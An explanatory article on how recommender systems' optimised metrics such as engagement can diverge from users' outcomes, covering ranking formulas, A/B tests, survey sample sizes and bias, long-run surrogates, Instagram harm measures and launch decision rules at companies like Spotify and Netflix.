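# Who decides when a recommender system's metrics and its users' outcomes disagree

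## What does a recommender system optimise, and how can that differ from what happens to its users?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large pool of items, the few that a particular person will see. Such systems choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the rows of films on Netflix, and items in news apps and online shops. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from search engines because they can offer items without a query and usually tailor their choices much more closely to the person.

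An optimised metric is a quantity that a recommender system is designed to increase, or that the team running it tries to increase, such as clicks, time spent or the number of people who come back each day. A user outcome is what happens to the people using the system, such as whether they end the evening satisfied, regret the hour they spent or come to harm. Outcomes are slow, costly or difficult to measure, so companies rely on proxies, which are quantities they can measure instead. The metric and the outcome often improve together, but sometimes the metric rises while surveys, complaints or research suggest that users are worse off. People then have to decide which evidence counts.

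### How a feed gets its order

The first recommenders asked people what they liked. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of the non-profit's 2020 workshop on the subject, starts in the mid-1990s with GroupLens, which asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum for single-keystroke ratings. Netflix began with star ratings. Getting people to rate everything they read or watched proved difficult, so designers turned to behaviour that the software records anyway, first clicks and purchases, and later comments and watch time. These recorded actions are called engagement.

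A modern system works in two steps. A machine-learning model, trained on past behaviour, estimates how likely this user is to like each candidate post, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula called the value model then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The item with the highest score goes to the top of the feed. X (2026) gives this formula in the documentation for its "For You" feed and lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, including blocking, muting and reporting, which have negative weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of terms and adjustments beyond this formula.

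Suppose two posts are candidates for the top slot, and the company weights a like at 1 and a comment or a reshare at 5.

| | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Predicted comment | 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Predicted reshare | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score from engagement | | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Predicted "worth your time" answer | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Score with the survey term | | 1.45 | 0.84 |

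Post B ranks higher on engagement alone. The company then adds a prediction of how the user would answer the survey question "Was this post worth your time?" and gives it a weight of 2. Post A now scores well above post B, although the posts, the user and the predictions of likes, comments and reshares haven't changed. Any survey weight above 0.475 would have reversed the order, so the ranking depends on the weight the company chose.

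The survey figures are mostly predictions, because companies put such questions to a small sample of users and train a model on the replies to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item surveys in this way, but one of them reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A survey term therefore adds information that clicks lack, but also a good deal of noise.

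### Optimisation at four levels

People who argue about what a platform "maximises" are often talking about different things. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes a stack of optimisation processes, and Cunningham and colleagues divide company objectives in a similar way. The useful levels for asking who decides are the model, the weights, the tests and the goals.

Training is the most automatic part. People choose which reactions the model should predict and what data to collect, and training then adjusts the model until its predictions match recorded behaviour as closely as possible. A model could predict comments perfectly without showing whether the comments did anyone any good.

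In August 2026 X published the weights it uses to rank posts in its feed, and Social Media Today listed them: 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply, about 20 for a share by copied link and −234 for a report. At those values, a report probability of roughly 1 in 4,700 cancels a 10% chance of a like. The report weight is so large partly because negative reactions are rare (about 0.5% as common as positive ones in a 2022 Facebook analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite), and a rare event needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all. The list is also an incomplete guide to what people see, because X did not release the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* explains.

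Companies also change these numbers often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out about an earlier release. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, follows X's "not interested" weight through five values between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. This is one user's reading of the code, so it deserves some caution. But two of the steps are increases of exactly 10% and the last is an increase of 5%, which looks much more like manual adjustment than the output of training.

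New weights normally go through an A/B test before they reach everyone. The company gives randomly chosen users the changed version and compares them with users who keep the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence that the change caused it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks and track quantities such as clicks, impressions (items shown to users) and quality scores. People choose which of the resulting estimates to look at, how long to wait and how much loss on one measure to accept for a gain on another. They often use guardrail metrics, which a change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a set limit.

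Success metrics sit above the tests, and a company uses them to judge whether a change or a team has succeeded. They include company-wide figures, such as daily active users and revenue, and effects over 6 to 12 months. Teams measure these longer-term effects against a holdout, a group of users who go without the new features for that time. Executives choose the success metrics, as Facebook's did in 2018 when the company adopted Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), a weighted count of comments, reshares and other interactions.

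Decisions at the upper levels can easily undo changes made at the lower ones. An engineer may add the survey term from the example at a weight of 2, but if the team's goal is impressions and the A/B test shows impressions falling, the change will probably never launch. Someone who has read only the ranking formula may therefore overestimate how much they know about what the company is optimising.

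### Why companies use engagement at all

Engagement data is cheap to collect, plentiful and available within seconds. Engagement also matters to the business, because a service needs people to use it. Partnership on AI notes that this is true of services funded by subscriptions and philanthropy as well as advertising, and that engagement dominates recommendation even at the BBC.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, meaning that more people keep coming back. In one experiment they cite, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, and over the next three months those users' time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These public figures measure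 time and impressions, however, and the finding on retention rests largely on what platforms reported at the workshop. The ranked feeds in these comparisons also used quality terms and other adjustments, so the differences can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone.

People in the industry often argue that company leaders care most about long-run retention and treat engagement as a means to it. On this account, leaders would give up a fair amount of engagement for more daily users, and they give teams engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. YouTube's history fits this argument. In 2012 it moved from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time, and it reported a short-term drop in clicks and a long-term gain in retention.

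*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that retention is hard to optimise directly because return visits are sparse and delayed, and no single recommendation is more than partly responsible for them. The researchers trained a model to predict from one day's behaviour whether a light user was about to become a regular one. It reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, which means that, given one user who made the change and one who did not, it would rank the right one higher about two times in three. Some shallow signals, such as clicks on Pins (Pinterest's name for its posts), were positively associated with the change, but the association turned negative once the researchers allowed for how many items each person had seen. Saves and deeper engagement stayed positive. A company could therefore easily reward the wrong clicks even if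 retention were its only goal.

The argument about leaders is plausible, but outsiders can hardly check it, because most ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction and nobody has to choose between them. Even if it is right, retention is only another proxy for users' outcomes, since people may return to a service because it serves them well or out of a habit they would like to break. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, presents the link between higher retention and greater consumer welfare as an expectation, and its model covers only what people choose to watch.

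### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. This happens in recommender systems in at least two ways.

One reason a metric can differ from users' outcomes is selection. Suppose that clicks reflect both how good an article is and how tempting its headline is. Clicks may track quality reasonably well across all articles, but tempting headlines will be heavily over-represented at the very top of a click ranking, which is the part users see. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 fits this pattern. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 to 2%, a larger share than average were classed as "bad for the world" based on users' survey answers, and a smaller share as "good for the world".

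The other is adaptation. Ovadya and Thorburn include users and content producers in their stack because these groups also adjust their behaviour to get what they want from the system. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

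An unranked feed is not better by default. When Facebook and Instagram tried chronological feeds in 2020, the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the ranked feeds had included quality terms that kept that share lower.

### Four ways a metric and an outcome part

From the start, the metric may be a poor proxy for what users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people reply to posts because they are angry, click only to find out more, and watch addictive videos out of temptation. In a study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 personal values, then scored the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds against the answers. Posts that clashed with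 a user's values were more likely to get into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which participants set their own weights on such values. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-driven ones. Stated values are also only a proxy, because a person can gain from reading something disagreeable. The Stanford team concedes that ranking by values could produce feeds that only echo personal taste.

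Even a sound metric can mislead if the test is too short. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing some quality terms for a random group of users. Their impressions were up by about 0.4% after a month, but their overall activity was lower after two years. A two-week test judged on those measures would probably have rejected YouTube's change and favoured Facebook's. The results that reversed were both measures of usage, so a longer test can correct a mistake about future usage without showing whether users were better off.

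An average can improve while some users become worse off. If a change raises satisfaction by 1 point for 95% of users and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%, the average rises by 0.45 points. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless for many people but potentially damaging to someone with an eating disorder. They also cite a YouTube change that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users. It is unclear how often averages are misleading in this way. Several platforms at the workshop said they frequently saw large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while other participants thought most ranking changes had fairly stable proportional effects across groups.

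Finally, a change can affect people who are not in the test. The long-running comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on producers or peers. Stray and colleagues count non-users among those with a stake in a recommender, and observe that what serves individuals can harm society, often over a longer period. A standard A/B test misses such effects. If a company tests a new ranking on 1% of viewers, for example, a publisher still gets 99% of its audience under the old one and has little reason to write different headlines. The headlines change after launch, when everyone sees them, including any users in a holdout.

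## How can a company tell whether a conflict between metric and outcome is real?

Suppose an A/B test of a new ranking shows time spent rising by 1%, while the share of surveyed users who report a bad experience in the past week rises from 20% to 21%. A logging fault, chance or a change in who answered the survey could each produce this apparent conflict. The company has to rule these out before it decides which measure matters more.

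### Faults, flukes and novelty

Faulty data is the easiest explanation to check. A video player that keeps counting while the app is in the background will raise watch time without anyone watching more. Random assignment can also break, for example if the new version crashes on old phones and those users disappear from the logs. Analysts can catch this by counting the users in each arm of the test. If the arms should be equal and the logs show 1,000,000 users in one and 1,005,000 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests. Analysts can also compare the arms on data from before the test, as *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) did with 200,000 users of a video platform.

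Companies run so many tests that chance alone can produce many apparent conflicts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, estimates that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 changes with no effect would give about 500 significant results on any one metric. A team that looks at 20 unrelated metrics in a single test has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to repeat the test, since a change with no effect has only a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the same direction again.

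Users also react to novelty. A badging feature at Pinterest raised daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. Participants at the workshop agreed that such shifts are common but disagreed about how often they would change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data. Effects on retention can build up slowly. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. A two-week test would then show only about 30% of the effect, assuming the remaining gap shrinks by the same percentage each day.

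Sometimes the data is sound but the metric rests on a wrong assumption about what the behaviour means. In a search engine that displays AI-generated answers, a user may leave without clicking because the page already answered the question, which researchers call good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking test in which clicks improved while predicted good abandonment declined, and another in which a click measure fell while predicted good abandonment rose. Specialists from the product team helped review individual experiments, checking how the change worked, whether users had to rephrase their queries and whether results differed by platform. Because good abandonment was predicted by a model, the reviewers were comparing two proxies.

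### Why surveys so often find nothing

A real rise in bad experiences is hard to detect. The number of answers needed in each arm is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting share and d is the change to be detected. The 16 is a rounding of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power). For a rise from 20% to 21%, this gives

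16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01² = 25,600 answers per arm.

If 2% of people respond, the company must invite 1.28 million users in each arm to take the survey. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) reported a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside LinkedIn's app. At that rate, the company must invite about 4.3 million users in each arm. Detecting a rise of half a point takes four times as many.

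The optimised metric has no such problem, because time spent is recorded automatically for every user. If the standard deviation of time spent is one and a half times its mean, a test with 1.28 million users in each arm would detect a change of about 0.5%. The rise from 20% to 21% is a 5% increase in the number of people with a bad experience, so the outcome has to change nearly ten times as much as time spent, in relative terms, for the same test to detect it.

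If the team collected 5,000 answers per arm, it would detect the rise only about one time in four. The other three times, the results would show a clear gain in time spent and "no significant change" in bad experiences. A hurried reader would take that to mean no harm, and the company could end up favoring the metric without anyone having decided that outcomes matter less.

Companies can't simply survey more people. LinkedIn waits at least 30 days between email surveys to the same member, and it found in its own tests that in-app surveys cause a short-term drop in business metrics. Broad outcomes such as well-being are even harder to measure, because Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes 40,000 answers per arm. Sentiment metrics are "often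 too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions", according to one internal Facebook document.

Narrow survey questions work better than broad ones. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not measurably change. A company that wants its surveys to influence launches should probably ask about specific experiences that the change could plausibly affect.

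### Who answers, and what the question asks

Collecting more answers reduces chance error but does nothing about the difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't. Duan and colleagues give the size of the resulting bias:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average of non-respondents − average of respondents)

If only 0.6% of people answer a survey, the average score is off by 99.4% of the gap between those who answered and those who didn't. At LinkedIn, active job seekers in the United States answered six times as often as other members, and their net promoter score, a measure from −100 to 100 of willingness to recommend the service, was 22 points higher. Reweighting the answers by job-seeking status and activity lowered the American score by about 6 points, roughly twice its margin of error.

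In an A/B test, a survey bias that is the same in both arms largely cancels out. But a change can also affect who answers, and Duan and colleagues warn that users who dislike a redesign are more likely to respond in the new version than in the old one. Even a very small difference in response rates can distort the result. Suppose 20% of users in both arms had a bad experience, and everyone answers at a rate of 2% except the unhappy users in the new version, who answer at 2.13%. In that arm, 21% of respondents will report a bad experience, which is one percentage point too high. The overall response rate would rise only from 2% to 2.026%, and a check on response rates would usually miss the difference even with 1.28 million users per arm.

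Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe a correction that TikTok uses. A model estimates how likely each user is to answer, and an answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding then counts twice as much as one from someone with a 2% chance. In one test, the share of responses reporting sexual content fell by 1.44% before the correction and by 3.9% after it. The method assumes that reluctant users who do answer resemble those who don't, which is hard to verify. Yu and colleagues also concede that some people may answer at random.

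Wording can also change survey results. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users often give significantly different answers when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. People also tend to choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which is why one YouTube survey offered four positive answers and only one negative.

Cunningham, in a 2023 essay, describes platforms trying several wordings of a survey question and keeping the one whose answers best match their internal measures of quality and sensitive content. Agreement between those answers and the measures is then only weak evidence that the measures are right. Cunningham adds that people often rate misinformation as "informative", and that answers to most such questions track engagement closely. Surveys and clicks can therefore agree even when both are poor guides to users' interests.

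### When the average hides the conflict

Even an accurate average may combine groups that respond differently. The X study described earlier found that posts clashing with users' values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed, and 404 Media reports that the effect was stronger among Democrats, whose replies to such posts led the algorithm to show them more. But checking each group separately requires a larger experiment. To detect the same one-point rise in a group that makes up 5% of users, at the same response rate, a company would need about 25.6 million users in each arm. Checking more groups would also produce more false alarms.

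A company can divide content in the same way. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

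| Outcome, engagement ranking compared with chronological | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |

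Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so a company looking only at that average would find no conflict. The conflict is in the political tweets, where users valued the algorithm's choices less than the tweets in a chronological feed. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers registered their 26 outcomes in advance and the significant results survived a strict correction for multiple tests.

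The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets that each person rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side hardly fell. Someone who cares about exposure to opposing views might therefore reject the feed that users said they wanted.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and people rated single tweets in a questionnaire rather than using a feed for months. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differed on political tweets in early 2023, but it can't show whether either feed left people better off over time.

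### Holdouts and surrogates

The most direct way to measure a long-run effect is to keep a holdout and wait. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new MSI ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. If half of those people were in the holdout, the survey could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 standard deviations. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but smaller effects or harm to a minority are still possible. In another holdout test that year, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.

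Holdouts are costly to maintain, and they deprive some users of improvements. They also provide long-run evidence mostly about changes that looked good or harmless at the start because, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, companies end obviously bad changes early.

Most teams therefore use short-run measures, called surrogates, to predict long-run effects. The simplest is the short-run effect on the same metric, such as a week's change in daily users as a guide to the change after six months. Workshop participants said this was often hard to beat. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a Netflix analysis of 1,098 test arms from 200 A/B tests, in which predictions after 14 days agreed with results after 63 days 95% of the time. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five changes that looked worth launching at 14 days no longer did at 63 days. Precision could be this much lower than overall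 agreement because only a minority of the changes looked worth launching at 14 days.

More elaborate surrogates combine several measures, and they need strong assumptions. The whole long-run effect of the change must pass through the measures chosen. The past relationship between those measures and the long-run result must also be causal, and it must hold for the new change. Each of these can fail:

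- A permanent ranking change goes on affecting users after the test ends, in ways that the first two weeks of data may not capture.
- People with a lot of free time both click more today and stay longer, so clicks can predict retention without causing it. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, estimates from ordinary observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.
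- Teams can exploit the relationship. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days and raise the first without the second.

Learning from past experiments avoids much of the second problem, because random assignment separates cause from habit. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed such a method at Google using 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They score a proxy by how closely its measured effect in one test tracks the true long-run effect:

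proxy quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise / signal)

Noise is the random error in measuring the proxy within one test, and signal is how much its true effect varies from test to test. More users reduce the noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| | True correlation with long-run effect | Noise ÷ signal in a small test | Quality, small test | Quality, ten times the users |
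|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Proxy B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The weaker but steadier proxy B does better in the small test and worse in the large one. Sigerson and colleagues cite *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), a newer paper by Netflix's Winston Chou, for the same conclusion.

Past experiments can mislead too. If one arm happens to contain more enthusiastic users, clicks and retention will both look better there even if the change did nothing. For many of Google's proxies, the correlation between this random error and the error in the long-run metric was about 0.6. An analyst who plots one measured effect against the other will therefore find a strong relationship even among placebo tests. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and compare the proxy in one half with the long-run result in the other.

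Google's best combination of proxies reached a quality of 0.30. Under the paper's statistical model, a proxy of that quality correctly predicts the direction of the long-run effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That average includes many changes with almost no effect, where the direction hardly matters, but the result is still modest for a well-resourced method.

Outright reversals between short-run and long-run results seem to be rare. Most of the workshop's participants thought so, and Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find an experiment that was significant in one direction and later significant in the other. But the exceptions cluster in changes to content quality, the changes most likely to set engagement against users' interests. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, for example, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group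 after a year. The long-run targets in this work are business results such as retention, so a company that wants to know about regret or harm also has to ask the holdout its survey questions.

### What field experiments on other rankings have found

Outside researchers can now test alternative rankings without a platform's help by asking volunteers to install browser extensions that filter or reorder their feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes one such experiment, in which, for a week before the 2024 American election, 1,256 X users saw more or fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. The change affected how participants felt about the other side.

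The effect of reducing toxic content on engagement varies. ProMarket (2025) describes an experiment that reduced the toxic content people saw. They spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and an index of engagement across Facebook, Twitter and YouTube fell by 0.054 standard deviations, so the conflict between engagement and reducing toxicity appears to be real in this case. Cunningham questioned a similar 2023 experiment, partly because different sorts of people may have dropped out of each group. Anyone who relies on volunteers with browser extensions needs to check for this difference.

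*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) was larger and longer, with 9,386 participants over six months on Facebook, X and Reddit. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that hostility between parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. There was no effect on well-being, and participants reported more negative experiences on social media. The polarisation effect is near the limit of what a study of this size can detect, so it needs replication. If the results are right, the main conflict is between two outcomes, less hostility between parties and more negative experiences, and the engagement results don't help to settle it.

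In other tests there was little or no conflict. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) used questionnaire answers to rank short videos, and both satisfaction and watch time rose. That test lasted only seven days, too short to support the paper's claim of "sustained user value".

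### Two measures of harm on Instagram

Measures can also disagree because they count different things, and Instagram is the best-documented case. Meta publishes prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant in 2019, worked on the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), a survey that asked users what had happened to them in the past seven days. According to an internal document reproduced by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, the survey asked a random sample of users about 22 issues because an earlier survey had covered only experiences that broke Meta's policies. Accounts of its size range from almost 240,000 users, in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, to 270,000 responses, in Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*.

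| | Prevalence | Béjar's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Views | Users, over seven days |
| What counts | Content that breaks Meta's rules | What users say they experienced |
| Nudity or sexual activity | 0.02–0.03% of views | 16.3% of users |

Newsmax's *Ex-Meta Exec* (2026) reports these figures from Béjar's testimony in a 2026 trial in New Mexico. Béjar called Meta's statistics misleading. The Straits Times' *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram report seeing unwanted nude* reports that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. In the same age group, 13% reported an unwanted sexual advance within a week.

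Meta replies that its policies have to be precise so that it can enforce them consistently. In the Wall Street Journal report *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), its spokesman Andy Stone said that the survey did not define unwanted advances precisely. The report also notes that the company had revised the first figures down. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition.

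The two figures for nudity don't contradict each other. If 0.025% of views show nudity and it is spread evenly, someone who sees about 710 items a week, or roughly 100 a day, has a 16.3% chance of seeing it at least once. Dividing one percentage by the other therefore can't support the claim, reported in IBTimes UK's *Meta Under Fire After Whistleblower Claims 100 Times More Teens Saw Graphic*, that some harms were up to 100 times more common than Meta's public figures indicated. But Béjar has a point about how readers interpret the public number, since content that makes up a tiny share of views can reach one user in six.

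The definitions also differ. A 2023 news report quoted by Media Matters said that Meta's rules did not clearly prohibit adults from flooding a teenager's posts with kiss emojis. Such behaviour can frighten a teenager without raising prevalence. But Mosseri said that most sexually explicit images are sent in private messages, and changing the feed ranking would do little about those.

Meta's objections to the survey have some merit, but probably not enough to dismiss it. With so many answers, random error is negligible. If teenagers who had received an unwanted advance were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 7% instead of 13%, which is still one in fourteen every week. A vague definition could inflate the figure further. Meta could have tested for that by asking a sample of respondents what had happened and counting the rule-breaking items the same people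 had seen.

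## What rules decide a launch when the measures disagree?

A test with clean data and plenty of users can still have a mixed result. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) gives examples from ShareChat, a large short-video platform, where a new version might bring fewer but longer sessions, or more views but fewer engagements. The launch review is the meeting or procedure for deciding whether such a change goes to all users. Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year, too many to debate each from scratch, so it relies on decision rules. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) defines these as standard procedures for choosing which version to launch based on a test's results.

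A company can combine its measures into one score, require a gain on one measure while limiting losses on the others, or have named people decide difficult cases. Many published rules mix these approaches.

### One weighted score

The overall evaluation criterion is a single number that represents the objective of a test. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, argue that companies need one because a test will very often improve one important metric and hurt another. Analysts can compute hundreds of other metrics to learn from, but companies use the criterion to decide whether to launch. Like the value model that ranks a feed, the criterion is often a weighted sum, but it sums the measured changes in metrics for a whole version of the product.

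The components of a launch criterion have to respond within a week or two and still predict the company's long-term goals. This excludes short-term profit, which a company can increase by raising its prices, and a search engine's share of queries, which can rise when its results get worse because people have to search again. Kohavi and Longbotham prefer sessions per user for a search engine, since dissatisfied users eventually go elsewhere. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) report in *Introduction and Motivation* that Microsoft's search engine Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other components, because revenue alone could lead to a site covered in ads. They add in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), the textbook that begins with this chapter, that a criterion often needs several rounds of adjustment.

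Choosing the weights is harder than choosing the components. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) addresses this problem for Amazon's supply chain, where a new policy may raise revenue but also require more investment. The paper discusses three ways to set the weights, all with drawbacks. A business leader can state them, but other leaders may disagree. Analysts can look for weights that would explain the company's past decisions, but such weights may not exist, and if they do, they will reflect any bad decisions. Analysts can also use a model to predict how much revenue a better customer experience would generate, but the model's accuracy is often impossible to check, and this method values a better experience only for the money it brings in.

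Ng and Imbens show how a decision changes as the weights change. In one of their two real examples, both metrics moved the wrong way, so no sensible weights could justify a launch. In the other, launching made sense if Amazon was willing to give up at least 100 units of one metric for each unit gained in customer experience. Calculating this break-even point is useful even when people can't agree on a weight, because the weights they prefer may all fall on the same side of it.

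A weight can also reflect how well a test measures something. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* proposes deciding Netflix tests by a weighted average of a proxy and the "north star", the long-run result the company wants to raise. The best weight for the noisy north star grows with the number of users. Anyone reviewing the weights should therefore ask whether a low weight on satisfaction means that the company cares little about it or that the survey is too small to rely on.

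*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains why Spotify doesn't combine its metrics into a single criterion. Developing a good one takes prolonged research and strong agreement within the company, and one criterion may not be enough for a diverse business. Experimenters can also find a complicated composite hard to interpret. A plain weighted sum also sets no limit on how far one metric can fall if another rises enough to offset it. If sessions and satisfaction have equal weights, a 12% rise in sessions will justify an 11% fall in satisfaction.

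### A success metric with guardrails

Spotify's experimentation platform recommends launching a change if and only if four conditions hold:

1. At least one success metric improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior, meaning that the test rules out a loss larger than the non-inferiority margin.
3. No success, guardrail or deterioration metric becomes significantly worse.
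4. No quality test finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as groups of the wrong size.

In an example from Schultzberg and colleagues, a team wants to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are the guardrail, in case the extra music merely replaces podcasts. The share of users who experience a crash is a deterioration metric, which the platform checks for significant worsening without setting a margin.

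The second condition requires a team to show that any loss is smaller than the margin, so finding no significant loss isn't enough. With a margin of −1%, the confidence interval for podcast minutes must lie entirely above −1%, and a test with too little data fails. The third condition can block a launch that meets the second. If a very large test finds a loss of 0.4%, give or take 0.2, the loss is well within the margin, but the platform won't recommend a launch because the loss is significant. Spotify therefore uses the margin to limit how much uncertainty a launch may carry, not to let teams give up 1% of a metric.

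Each extra success metric raises the risk of a false positive, so Spotify divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of success metrics. Guardrails don't need this correction. A change has to pass all of them, so adding one never gives a harmful change another chance to launch.

It does give a harmless change one more chance to fail. If each of 10 independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all 10 pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Spotify would then reject almost nine harmless changes in ten. It therefore reduces the false-negative rate for each metric:

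false-negative rate per metric = β / (G + 1)

Here β is the false-negative rate the company accepts for the whole decision, and G is the number of guardrails. The 1 added to G covers the success metrics as a group. With β at 20% and 10 guardrails, each metric gets a rate of 1.8%, so it needs a power of 98.2%. At a one-sided 5% significance level, that takes about 2.3 times as many users as a power of 80%. The full rule also includes a small adjustment for the deterioration and quality tests.

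Under the definitions in Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, the correction protects harmless changes from rejection, although the paper describes it as protection against missing a real regression. The margin and the false-positive rate protect users from harm. A company that skips the correction will block too many good changes. Its teams will then probably want fewer guardrails or wider margins, which could reduce users' protection.

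The same Spotify page advises teams to start with simple tests for significant worsening and to set margins once they have some experience, because beginners tend to make the margins too tight or too loose.

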